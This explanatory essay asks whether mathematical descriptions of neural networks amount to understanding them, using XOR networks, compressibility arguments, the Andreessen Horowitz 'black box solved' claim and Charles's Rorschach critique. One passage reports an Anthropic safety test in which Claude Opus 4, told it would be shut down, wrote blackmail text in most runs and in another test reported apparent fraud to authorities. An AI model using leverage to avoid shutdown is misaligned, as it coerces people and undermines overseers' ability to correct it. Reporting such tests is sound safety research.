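# Whether a mathematical description of a neural network amounts to understanding it, and the Rorschach-test critique of deep learning theory

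## What a trained network is and which descriptions of it exist

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small connected calculating units. A computer adjusts the numbers inside the units until the function does some task well, such as recognising objects in photographs, playing Go or predicting the next word of a text. Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that works with networks of many layers, and today's large language models come from it. Anyone with a network's file can read every number in it and repeat every step of its arithmetic. Yet many researchers say they do not understand why the networks behave as they do. Others answer that anyone who can write down all the mathematics understands the network well enough. Much of the disagreement depends on which mathematics each side means and what each wants it to explain.

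### Units, layers and weights

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) starts with a single unit. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, sums the products, adds another number called the bias, and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With weights 1 and 1 and bias −1, a unit using ReLU outputs ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 for the inputs 1 and 1, and ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0 for the inputs 0 and 1.

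Units side by side form a layer. Each layer takes the outputs of the layer before it as its inputs. The layers between the original inputs and the final output are called hidden layers. Without the ReLU step, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

The logical function "exclusive or" shows why hidden layers matter. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single perceptron, an early kind of unit, cannot compute it. Jurafsky and Martin explain the proof geometrically. A perceptron divides the plane of inputs with one straight line, giving 1 on one side and 0 on the other, and no straight line separates the points (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1).

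Two hidden ReLU units solve the problem, and they can do so in more than one way. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of their textbook *Deep Learning*, give the solution called network A here:

A = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

Network B is the absolute difference of the two inputs, written with ReLUs. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023) uses it as the baseline solution to the same task:

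B = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

Both networks have the same architecture (two inputs, two hidden units and one output) and differ only in their weights and biases. The table gives the values of the hidden units and the output for the four inputs the task defines and for one outside the task.

| Input (x1, x2) | A: hidden units | A: output | B: hidden units | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
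| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

A and B produce the same outputs, but their hidden units behave differently. In A, the input pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same hidden values, so nothing computed from those values can depend on which of the two inputs was 1. In B, those two pairs activate different hidden units, while (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce the same hidden values.

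### How training finds the weights

People picked the weights of networks A and B by hand. In practice, a training procedure finds a network's weights, using a loss function to measure error. For exclusive or, Goodfellow and colleagues use the mean squared error, which is the average over the four inputs of the squared difference between the output and the correct answer. Networks A and B both have a loss of 0. The best a model without hidden units can do is output 0.5 for every input, which gives a loss of 0.25.

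Gradient descent is the usual way to lower the loss. It starts from small random weights and works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps many times. Language models are trained the same way at a larger scale. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, they can have billions or even trillions of parameters (the weights and biases together), and training repeats the task of predicting the next word trillions of times.

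Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the training examples specify what the last layer should produce but not what any hidden layer should do. Gradient descent could arrive at network A or at an equivalent solution, depending on the starting weights, and it would seldom find weights that are such tidy whole numbers. A trained network is the result once training stops and the weights stay fixed.

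A trained network is useful mainly for inputs that were not in its training data. Performing well on such inputs is called generalisation, as opposed to only memorising the training examples. The exclusive-or function has just four possible inputs, all of them in the training data, so generalisation becomes a question only if the network is given values other than 0 and 1.

### Three things that go by the name of a mathematical description

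The fullest account of a trained network is the list of all its weights and operations, from which anyone can compute any output. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) calls this "a complete description". For network A, it consists of nine numbers (four weights and two biases in the hidden layer, two weights and a bias at the output) and the rule for ReLU. For a language model, it includes billions of numbers. Researchers can inspect all of them, along with the activation of every internal component on any prompt. Yet Quanta Magazine says these numbers "don't add up to an explanation", since a reader could hardly use them to predict the response to a new prompt.

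The training recipe is distinct from the trained network and consists of the architecture, the data, the loss function and the learning rule. Apart from the data, it is short. Lillicrap and Kording note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained result has millions of weights. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, an essay for general readers, Gyges writes that people wrote the recipe and know what is in it, but so far they discover what gradient descent put into the weights mostly by trial and error.

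The same recipe can produce different trained networks. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) reports a sweep of gradient-descent runs on exclusive or, with two hidden ReLU units as in A and B. The 296 networks that converged reached six qualitatively different solutions. Each hidden unit switches on at a boundary line in the plane of inputs, and for all but two of the 592 units, that line ran in one of four directions. So the recipe narrowed the possibilities considerably but left several mechanisms open. If the recipe also fixed the starting weights and every random choice, it would single out one network, but finding out which one would mean running the training.

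A mathematical description can also cover a whole class of networks or training runs, in which case it is a theory of deep learning. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (2026), for example, studies a case close to the one discussed here. It analyzes how a common form of gradient descent trains two-layer ReLU networks on exclusive or, and it leaves the number of units, the number of training steps and the step size as symbols. Such statements can apply to networks that nobody has trained yet, but they need not give the weights of any particular network.

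Someone who claims that the mathematics of neural networks is known may therefore mean any of these descriptions, and the strength of the claim depends on which one they mean. Whoever built the network has access to the complete description and the recipe, but a theory has to be found and then tested.

### What somebody may want explained

What needs explaining also varies. Someone may ask about a single output, such as why network A gave 1 for the input (1, 0). The complete description gives the answer in a line. The inputs sum to 1, the first hidden unit outputs 1, the second outputs ReLU(0) = 0, and the network's output is 1 − 2 × 0 = 1. A large network's output can be traced in the same way, but the trace runs through billions of multiplications. Gyges gives the example of a language model that wrote a poem about bees on request. The request explains why it wrote a poem, and the poems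 and bees in its training data explain something more. He still doesn't know exactly how the weight matrices produced those words, although he could in principle have every number in them.

Four separate traces would show that network A gives 1 whenever exactly one input is 1, but a general description better explains why. The output depends only on the sum of the inputs, and it rises until the sum reaches 1 and then falls. This description covers all four cases and many others.

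Neither answer explains why training produced that pattern. If training ends in a network like A rather than one like B, the final weights show that outcome, but the reason must lie in the training recipe, the starting point and the path gradient descent took from there. Grokking raises the same question for larger networks. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before a holiday. For a long time the network seemed only to memorise its examples, then fairly suddenly it began to do well on unseen data. Such a shift typically comes with a fall in measures of the network's internal complexity. Complete descriptions of the network before and after the change would not explain what caused it.

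### What a summary leaves out

The description "the output is 1 when exactly one input is 1" is shorter than the formula for either A or B. It predicts every output as long as the inputs are only 0s and 1s. But it fits both networks equally well, so it cannot explain how either of them works.

The two networks can give different outputs once the inputs may take values between 0 and 1. On the square whose corners are the four logical inputs, the two functions agree along the edges and differ at every point inside. The gap is widest at the centre, (0.5, 0.5), where A gives 1 and B gives 0. A stays at 1 along the diagonal from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and B stays at 0 along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Neither is wrong, because exclusive or is defined only at the corners. If the inputs stand for the probabilities of two events, each one half, the chance that exactly one happens is 1, as A gives,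 when one of them must occur but both cannot, and 0, as B gives, when they always occur together.

Such differences also appear between trained networks. *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem* (2019) trained small ReLU networks on the four corners and found that different runs learned different functions between the corners, some more often than others. Outside the square, the logical summary fails. At (2, 0), A gives 0 and B gives 2, and at (2, 2), A gives −2. *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) reports the same weakness in a trained network with two hidden ReLU units, which solved the task by joining two separate regions into a stripe. This solution does not generalise beyond the range of the training data. A summary of a network's behaviour therefore needs a stated range of inputs, and evidence from inside that range may not distinguish between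 two mechanisms.

"A works from the sum of the inputs" and "B works from their difference" are better summaries for this example. Both are short, each is true of only one of the networks, and with a little detail they predict what happens at (0.5, 0.5). Finding them required looking at the formulas. It is less clear whether networks that nobody designed can be read as safely, and even small ones are difficult to read. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested two candidate algorithms against the internal activations of one small exclusive-or network, and both fitted perfectly.

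### Marr's three levels

Much of this debate borrows a set of distinctions from the British neuroscientist David Marr. He separated what a system computes, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the physical form in which the algorithm runs. Networks A and B compute the same thing on 0s and 1s but use different algorithms, one based on a sum and the other on a difference. Either could be run on a graphics chip, on a laptop or with pencil and paper without changing the answer or the algorithm.

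Which level the weights describe depends on the network. In network A, the formula is so short that a reader can almost see the algorithm in it. A language model's formula is just as exact, but a reader still cannot use it to state the algorithm in terms a person could follow, so the weights are closer to a description of the lowest level. Much of the disagreement is about the middle level, specifically whether networks have algorithms that people could state compactly, and whether anyone needs to know those algorithms to understand the network.

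### The question and four answers to it

*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) asks what it would mean to understand an artificial network when researchers know all its connections, the dynamics of every neuron, the rule used to train it and its full training history. The same question applies to deep learning. Does a mathematical description of a neural network amount to understanding it? If so, which description does, and what does it let us understand?

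Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that experts do understand these systems, because people designed and built them and know what they are for. A more sceptical view goes back to Adam Charles, who compared deep learning theory to a Rorschach test in 2018. On this view, analysts may be finding the mathematics of their own fields in the networks, and a description that fits is not yet evidence that they have understood anything. Supporters of a mathematical theory of training expect understanding to come from general laws that predict how whole classes of networks learn. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead study the inside of a single trained network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes their aim as explaining how a model "transforms and combines" information across its layers to produce behaviour.

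## The view that the equations or the training code are understanding enough

People who hold that the mathematics of neural networks is already known usually mean one of two things. Some mean that the trained network's weights are all recorded, so anyone can calculate how a given input led to a given output. Others accept that nobody can interpret the weights, and mean that the training procedure is known, since people wrote it and teach it to students.

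### Deducing an output from the weights

On the deductive view, the arithmetic that leads from an input to an output already explains the output. Salvaggio (2025) takes a similar position in *The Black Box Myth*. He writes that we know how language models work, which is by associating words in a vast space of numerical vectors. In his view, the only opaque part is how specific correlations emerge from the training data, and the AI industry profits from making its products look more mysterious than they are.

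Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave the deductive view its best philosophical support in "Studies in the Logic of Explanation" (1948), where they argued that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and the particular conditions. One of their examples is a thermometer plunged into hot water, where the mercury first drops and then rises. The glass warms first and expands, which makes more room for the mercury. Then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass does. Both the drop and the rise follow from the laws of heat and the facts about the thermometer, and the same deduction made beforehand would have predicted them.

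A network fits this pattern well. Its formula, which holds for every input, serves as the law, and the input supplies the conditions. The formula describes only one network, but Kepler's laws describe only the planets of one sun and still count as laws. The derivation is also exact, unlike derivations in most sciences. If explanation required only deduction from laws and conditions, we would already have an explanation for every output of every network.

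However, deducing a fact is not always enough to explain it. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun. We can also deduce the height from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. The same is true of network A, the first of the two exclusive-or networks above. If its output is 1 and its first input was 1, we can deduce that its second input was 0, but the output did not cause that input to be 0.

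Hempel and Oppenheim themselves noticed a further difficulty. Kepler's laws can be derived from Kepler's laws combined with Boyle's law of gases, but this derivation explains nothing because its conclusion is already among its premises. Deriving a network's general behaviour from its complete description comes close to this, because the formula already fixes the output for every input.

In a network of ReLU units, a derivation for one input also covers other inputs that leave the same units on and off. For the input (0.2, 0.3), network A's first hidden unit outputs 0.5 and its second outputs 0. While the first unit is on and the second is off, the formula simplifies to x1 + x2, so this derivation covers every input whose sum lies between 0 and 1. When the sum is above 1, both units are on and the formula becomes 2 − (x1 + x2). When it is below 0, both are off and the output is 0. These three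 pieces describe network A completely. But a network with 100 hidden ReLU units could have up to 2^100 combinations of units on and off, about 10^30, and one derivation gives the formula for only one of them. In a large network, someone who has followed one derivation therefore has to start again for most other inputs.

A looser form of the deductive view replaces the billions of steps with a phrase such as "it follows statistical patterns". Salvaggio applies this to a safety test by the AI company Anthropic, in which its model Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional firm. Emails in the prompt revealed that an engineer planned to shut the model down, and implied that he was cheating on his spouse. In 84% of the runs, the model's text described blackmail. Salvaggio says the model followed statistical patterns shaped by the prompt, which may well be true, but is equally true of the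 other 16%. He gives the same explanation for another test, in which Claude reported apparent fraud to the authorities. An explanation that fits every outcome is no use for predicting which one will occur. Gyges accepts that networks are "just statistics" and compares this to knowing that rivers are just water, which is little help in understanding any given river.

### The claim that the black-box problem had been solved

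The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made a much stronger claim in a statement dated 6 December 2023, which its partner Martin Casado submitted to a US Senate forum on AI risk. Casado (2023) argued in his *Written Statement* that open-source AI is safer than closed AI because thousands of people can examine each line of code for flaws. He answered the objection that nobody can explain how AI models reach their conclusions by claiming that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem". The statement does not name any of these advances.

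The firm had already made a similar claim to President Biden in an open letter that November, and it repeated the claim in evidence to the UK Parliament. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes the claim that recent advancements "have resolved this issue". The letter's signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack.

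Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks rejected the claim. Neel Nanda, who leads that work at Google DeepMind, wrote that almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false. In *Lies and deception*, Lovely also quotes him as saying it was "massively against the scientific consensus", and reports that Casado later retracted it. Carmack said that he had not proofread the letter and that the statement was "clearly incorrect". Both accounts come from opponents of the firm's politics, but the Senate statement is in Casado's own words.

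Where the firm got the idea is less certain. Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, partly blamed the way Anthropic promoted its interpretability research. Commenters on his post replied that Anthropic's researchers had always said much remained to be done, and that the error was the firm's own.

Casado's argument also depended on treating a trained network like ordinary software. A reviewer can spot a faulty line of code by comparing what it does with what its author meant it to do. Nobody chose an individual weight to do a particular job. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* contrasts this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, and says Deep Blue's engineers could have explained exactly what each number in the program meant. Publishing a network's weights lets more people look at them, but it doesn't give those people an intended purpose to check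 the weights against.

### Understanding the recipe without the result

Lillicrap and Kording reject the view that a complete description of a neural network amounts to understanding it, because even with one they cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog or prefers one Go move to another. They argue that the training code does provide understanding, since they understand it themselves and teach it to students who come to understand it too.

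Proponents of this view judge understanding by what it lets a person do. Someone with a compact description of a network, consisting of its architecture, loss function and learning rule, can change any of these, predict roughly what will follow, and build a system for a new problem. In their thought experiment, a person who is given a trained image classifier but has no idea how it learned can use it for its existing task and little else.

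Salvaggio's case is also strongest here. He separates interpretability from transparency, by which he means disclosure of the training data, the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model) and the criteria the company used to judge the data. People made these decisions, so a company can explain them, and the public can hold it to account for them, without anyone deciphering the model's neurons.

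But people can write a training recipe without knowing why it works. Stephen Wolfram (2024), in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, doubts that anyone knows which parts of the standard setup are essential and which are leftovers from the 1940s. He tested this by removing or replacing parts. In one experiment, each unit received input from at most two others, instead of from the whole layer before it, and the network still learned his test function. He then replaced the adjustable numbers with a grid of cells, each following one of a few fixed rules, and replaced gradient descent with random changes, keeping any change that did not make the result worse. Most of these grids learned the function too. The experiments show that people can know every line of a recipe without knowing which lines matter, but the function was simple, so they do not show that a language model could do without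 the usual parts. Working out which parts matter is a task for theories of training.

Knowing the training code is also not enough to predict what training will produce, as the 2026 sweep of exclusive-or networks showed. Gyges notes that no method exists for working out from a language model's training code which poem the model will write.

### Why a trained network may not compress

Lillicrap and Kording use compressibility to explain why the training code can be understood when the trained network cannot. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player can avoid ever losing by following three rules. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well, and players' long efforts to distil the game into instructional books have largely failed. Lillicrap and Kording describe the rules of good Go as heavy-tailed, meaning that a player who has learned any small number of them still has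 a lot to gain from the rest.

They attribute part of this to the size of the game. If a reasonable game has 800 moves with 100 possibilities each, there are 10^1600 such games, and a piece of knowledge that rules out half of them leaves 5 × 10^1599. But a large game can still have a short rule for perfect play. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of objects from a single heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. To play perfectly, a player writes the heap sizes in binary and, whenever possible, leaves an even number of 1s in every column. Checking whether the number of 1s is even or odd is exclusive or applied to many inputs. The rule is the same even if each heap has a billion objects. So the evidence that Go does not compress is that people have searched hard for a short rule set and not found one, and a later discovery could always overturn it.

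The argument is stronger for networks that deal with the everyday world. Lillicrap and Kording use the example of balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. These facts do not follow from any principle, so people have to learn them one by one. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people recognise about 30,000 categories of object, and people know many such facts about each. A network that matches human performance has to store comparable knowledge, and a short summary would leave most of it out. Lillicrap and Kording expect good compact models where the world is simple, as with the reflex that keeps the eyes steady while the head moves.

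Lillicrap and Kording cite an image classifier that matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark 2012 network, with a fiftieth of the parameters. As of 2019, though, engineers could not readily shrink networks for that kind of task below about 100,000 parameters, and Lillicrap and Kording stress that the small versions were no easier for people to understand. Even networks that read handwritten digits were hard to translate into a form people could follow. Shrinking a network therefore doesn't necessarily make it easier to explain, and can even make it harder. Gyges predicts that a fully optimised network would have no correct explanation smaller than itself.

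Lillicrap and Kording conclude that a description of a learning system should have two parts: the principles (architecture, loss function and learning rule), which are compact enough for people to understand, and the data, which are not compact and which people can only refer to. They recommend the same division to neuroscientists, and think they should ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works. Human DNA holds at most 6 billion bits, many of them redundant, so what the genome specifies about the brain must be far more compact than what a lifetime of experience adds.

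### The comparison with a gas, and writing a network by hand

Temperature and pressure describe a gas well enough to predict and control it, even though nobody can list the state of every molecule. Some neuroscientists hope to find a similar middle level of description for the brain, and one could hope for the same in a trained network.

Lillicrap and Kording think the comparison with a gas fails. Averages describe a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and each soon loses all trace of its past. In a brain, each cell may be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. They make this point about brains, but it also applies to trained networks, where each weight depends on the whole training run. They add that a compact middle-level model could not perform the task when success depends on many details about the world.

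This objection applies more to what a network has learned than to how training proceeds. Wolfram points out that large machine learning systems show smooth, regular curves when researchers plot totals such as the loss during training, much as many molecules together behave like a smooth fluid. He doubts that these regularities reveal how the system processes information. A summary quantity like temperature may therefore exist for training runs even if none exists for what a network knows about balloons.

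Lillicrap and Kording would change their minds about trained networks if people could write a network for image recognition or Go directly in code, with no training. They suggest that a useful middle-level language would make this possible. Network A passes this test, because someone who knows that the output should rise until the inputs sum to 1 and then fall can write down its weights by hand. No one could do so for the networks that Lillicrap and Kording had in mind.

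The test is fairer for software than it would be for a valley. A geologist can understand how a valley formed without being able to make one, since that takes rivers and a great deal of time, but anyone who knows an algorithm can write the software. The test also applies on a smaller scale, so a researcher who claims to know how a network adds two numbers should be able to write a small network that adds them in the same way.

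### Computations without a shortcut

"Does not compress" can mean that something takes a lot of information to describe, as with balloons, or that its short description takes an enormous amount of computation to use, as with Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. The rules, the training code and a record of the random choices together determine its weights, and everything except that record would fit in a few pages. A short description of the network therefore exists in principle, but getting a move from it requires first repeating millions of games of self-play.

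Wolfram calls a computation irreducible if the only way to learn its result is to run every step. He thinks training usually finds processes of this kind because they are so common among possible programs. In one experiment, he looked for a grid, with each cell following one of two simple rules, that would keep a pattern alive for exactly 50 steps. Random changes easily found solutions, which differed from run to run. Most had no recognisable mechanism and just happened to work. A person can build a simple solution by using the second rule once, in the right place, but the search did not normally find it.

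This result matters for Lillicrap and Kording's account because surviving for 50 steps is a simple goal. The complexity came from the search method and did not require a messy world. If ordinary training works the same way, a network might be unreadable even when its task has a short, readable solution.

Wolfram concludes that one can trace every step of such a system but should not expect a general account of why it works. He also thinks a system that people could understand throughout would have to give up the full power of computation. His evidence is weaker than these conclusions suggest. He infers irreducibility largely from how complicated the pictures of his systems look, and he does not prove it for any trained language model. The experiment with the 50 steps used random changes to a grid of rules, which is quite different from gradient descent on a network. A network's answer is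 also quick to compute because each pass runs through a fixed number of layers, so irreducibility would be an obstacle mainly to a summary that covers many inputs at once.

### Short explanations of particular behaviours

Wolfram allows an exception that also answers much of the compressibility argument. He writes that every irreducible system contains pockets where shortcuts exist, and that the laws of physics describe such pockets. A function may have no short description even though many facts about it have short explanations. In a telephone directory, for example, no rule generates the numbers, so the book hardly compresses, but alphabetical order explains where each name appears.

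Networks seem to contain such cases. A language model that said 9.11 was larger than 9.9 gave the right answer once researchers at Transluce suppressed internal activity associated with dates and Bible verses, where 11 does come after 9. That explains one mistake in a sentence, but almost nothing else about the model. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda calls networks "only kind of a black box" and compares his field to biology, which has learned a great deal without the elegant laws of physics. He grants that trained networks may be too complex for anyone to understand fully.

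Lillicrap and Kording could accept all this and answer that the heavy tail remains. The disagreement is then about which questions people need answered. Explaining a pocket may be enough for someone who wants to know why a model misjudges decimals, but assurance that a model will never do a certain thing requires an explanation that covers the tail as well.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly added small, orderly cases. In the 2026 sweep of exclusive-or networks, nearly all the boundary lines ran in one of four directions, so a reader can replace a pair of arbitrary-looking weights with a choice among four directions. Gradient descent produced much more order there than Wolfram's random changes did in his grids. A 2025 review reported a drop in internal complexity for grokking, which suggests that how far a network compresses depends partly on when training stops. Gyges also describes 2025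 research reporting that language models add whole numbers by placing them on a circle or helix and rotating.

People already knew short rules for addition and exclusive or, so success with these tasks fits Lillicrap and Kording's view that compact models exist where the world is simple. It counts more clearly against Wolfram's expectation that training will tend to miss the simple solution. Gyges estimates that researchers can explain only a very small number of the other things language models do as precisely as one would explain a can opener.

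## The Rorschach-test critique of deep learning theory

Some language models add whole numbers by rotating them around a circle, but this finding explains very little else about those models. Theories of deep learning, by contrast, aim to cover whole classes of networks, and by 2018 there were many such theories. In *Interpreting Deep Learning*, Charles (2018) saw their variety as a reason to be cautious about all of them.

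### Many lenses on the same networks

Charles wrote the essay in Princeton's neuroscience department, and his first concern was practical. Engineers had adopted deep networks faster than anyone could explain them, and nobody could reliably say when or why one would make a mistake. An error in reading a medical scan can do far more harm than a bad machine translation. Researchers had also built adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person barely notices, yet the network misclassifies them.

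He sorted the theories into three styles of analysis. Some theorists look for weights and non-linear functions that would let a network carry out a task mathematicians already know. Others ask what networks of a certain kind can and cannot do, or how the loss varies across all their possible weights. A third group studies the training algorithm and whether it can find good weights efficiently.

Within these styles, researchers interpreted the networks through many lenses, or bodies of mathematics. Charles lists 22 kinds of analysis and says the list is incomplete. Some researchers took renormalisation (a way of describing a system at coarser and coarser scales), statistical mechanics and quantum entanglement from physics. Others used energy landscapes from chemistry, wavelets from signal processing, algebraic topology, or experiments from psychology. Charles noticed that the physics interpretations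 came from people trained in physics, and the connections to wavelets and sparsity came from people already well known for work on those subjects.

This reminded Charles of the Rorschach test, in which a psychologist shows people ambiguous inkblots and asks what they see. He thought the comparison was especially apt because the psychologist is interested in the reasoning behind an answer as well as the answer itself.

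His explanation is that a large enough neural network can approximate almost any function, given the right weights. So a specialist who knows a procedure well can usually find some network that carries it out, and can then describe networks in terms of that procedure. But showing that some network works this way is much easier than showing that training produces such networks.

The pattern in researchers' backgrounds is weaker evidence than it appears, because physicists would probably be the first to notice if trained networks did behave like systems in statistical physics. Claims about a trained network can also be checked against its weights and outputs, whereas an inkblot has no correct reading. The comparison is fair only to the extent that researchers don't make those checks.

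### Sparse coding as a neural network

The lens that Charles works through in equations comes from his own background, since he wrote his doctoral thesis on sparse signals. Sparse coding describes a signal, such as a small piece of an image, as a sum of a few patterns from a fixed collection called a dictionary. Let y be the signal, let the columns of a matrix A be the patterns, and let b list how much of each pattern to use. The aim is to bring Ab close to y while keeping most entries of b at zero. One standard method looks for the b that minimises

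½‖y − Ab‖² + λR(b)

The first term measures the error, R is a penalty for using patterns, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The method starts from a guess and repeats this step:

b' = P(b + Aᵀ(y − Ab))

Here y − Ab is the part of the signal that the current guess does not reproduce. Multiplying it by Aᵀ measures how well each pattern matches this remainder, and the step adds the result to the guess. The function P then shrinks the entries and sets small ones to zero. If the entries cannot be negative and R is their sum, P(z) is ReLU(z − λ).

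Multiplying out the brackets gives

b' = P((I − AᵀA)b + Aᵀy)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves b unchanged. This has the same form as a network layer, with weights I − AᵀA and bias Aᵀy. Ten repetitions of the step therefore look like a network with ten layers.

Charles prints the weights as AᵀA + I, but a small example shows that the sign has to be negative. Take two patterns of length 1 whose inner product, a measure of their overlap, is 0.5. Let the signal be exactly the first pattern, and let λ be 0.1. Each layer then computes

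b1' = ReLU(0.9 − 0.5 b2)

b2' = ReLU(0.4 − 0.5 b1)

Starting from zero, the first layer gives 0.9 and 0.4, so both patterns seem to be present at first. The second layer gives 0.7 and 0, the third 0.9 and 0.05, the fourth 0.875 and 0, and the fifth 0.9 and 0, after which the values stay the same. Each unit has suppressed the other in proportion to their overlap, and only the correct pattern remains, at a value slightly reduced by the penalty. With the printed sign, the first value would go from 0.9 to 2.9 to 7.525 and keep growing. The misprint doesn't affect his argument.

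The algebra is correct, but it describes an unusual network. The table compares the properties the match requires with those of the ordinary feedforward networks described at the start.

| The match requires | An ordinary feedforward network has |
|---|---|
| Identical weights in every layer | Separate weights for each layer |
| Symmetric weights, so that unit 1 affects unit 2 exactly as unit 2 affects unit 1 | No such restriction |
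| The same number of units in every layer | Layers that may differ in size |
| A bias that depends on the input and enters at every layer | Biases that stay fixed after training, and an input that enters at the first layer |
| A non-linear function that suits the penalty R | Often ReLU, which suits a common choice of R |

An engineer can build a network that meets all five conditions, and sparse coding then describes that network correctly by design. Ordinary training does not enforce the first, second or fourth condition. The derivation provides a how-possibly explanation, meaning an account of how a network could produce its behaviour, without evidence that any given trained network does so in that way.

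Someone could go further and search a trained network for a single dictionary A that accounts for the weights and biases of all its layers. Finding one would make the case for sparse coding much stronger. They could also loosen the theory, for example by allowing a different dictionary at each layer, so that the weights no longer have to be identical. But every condition they drop makes it easier for the theory to fit a network that is doing something else.

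### How much a good fit is worth

Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that 1,000 lenses have been proposed and 100 of them are right, so a lens picked at random has a 10% chance of being right. Every right lens fits the networks it describes, but so do 95% of the wrong ones, because networks and theories are both flexible. Then 100 right lenses and 855 wrong ones fit, and learning that a lens fits raises the chance that it is right from 10% to 100/955, or about 10.5%.

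Now suppose each lens makes a prediction that is sure to come true if the lens is right but has only a 5% chance of coming true if the lens is wrong. All 100 right lenses pass this test, along with 45 of the 900 wrong ones. Passing therefore raises the chance that a lens is right to 100/145, or about 69%. Nearly 60 independent fits of the weaker kind would have the same effect.

A prediction is therefore most useful when it would probably fail if the lens were wrong. Symmetric weights in an ordinary network would be such a prediction for sparse coding, because nothing in the usual training recipe forces weights to be symmetric. The 95% figure is harder to estimate for real theories, but applying a method to networks with random weights gives some idea of how easily the method produces the expected result.

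The same arithmetic limits what the Rorschach comparison can show. A fit raised the probability that a lens was right only slightly, but it did not lower it, so having many lenses that fit is not evidence that all of them are wrong. If 20 lenses were rivals, of which at most one could be right, their average chance of being right could not exceed 5%, which would be a good reason to doubt any one of them. This limit does not apply if the lenses are compatible, because more than one of them could be right.

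### When several descriptions are true

Charles himself points out that simpler algorithms also allow several interpretations. His example is the Kalman filter, which engineers use to track a changing quantity, such as an aircraft's position, from noisy measurements. He names three ways to derive it, and working through one step of the filter with a single number shows how they agree. Suppose the current estimate of a position is 10, with a variance (a measure of uncertainty) of 4, and a new measurement is 13, with a variance of 2.

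Someone who thinks in terms of least squares chooses the x that minimises (x − 10)²/4 + (x − 13)²/2, which is 12. Someone who thinks in terms of probability treats the estimate and the measurement as two bell curves, multiplies them, and finds that the product also peaks at 12. The remaining derivation uses the orthogonality principle, which says that the error left after an update must be uncorrelated with the measurement. This means moving the estimate 4/(4 + 2), or two thirds, of the way from 10 to 13, which again gives 12.

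Nobody would conclude from this that engineers are projecting their own training onto the filter. Charles attributes the difference from deep networks to the filter's simplicity. It consists of a few linear algebra operations, and people fully understand what it does, so they can check each derivation against the same known result. Researchers who study deep networks through different lenses mostly have no such result to check against. Two researchers can each explain part of what a network does without either being able to show that the two accounts are consistent.

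The objection that several true descriptions can coexist is nonetheless a good one, and it applies to many of the 22 entries. A result about how many different functions an architecture can represent doesn't compete with a result about how quickly gradient descent converges, because they concern different questions. One entry concerns the equivalence of deep networks to Gaussian processes, a standard statistical tool, in certain limiting cases. Where such an equivalence has been proved, it stays true whatever anyone discovers about sparse coding. It is still an open question whether networks of ordinary size are close enough to the limit for the theorem to be informative about them. So we learn little from counting lenses, though the fact that descriptions can coexist is not evidence for any particular one.

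Charles proposes separating universal results, which hold however one analyses a network, from those specific to one network configuration. He also wants theorists to work out how a network's function, its general mathematical properties and the training method affect one another. He saw a healthy debate of this kind already under way over the information bottleneck, a theory that describes learning as a form of compression.

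His distinction combines the question of whether a result depends on the mathematical language used with the question of how many networks it covers, and these are better kept separate. For example, it is true in any mathematical language that network A's output depends only on the sum of its inputs, but this is a fact about a single network. The Rorschach criticism does not apply to a result of this kind, even though the result is not universal.

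### Machine learning as alchemy

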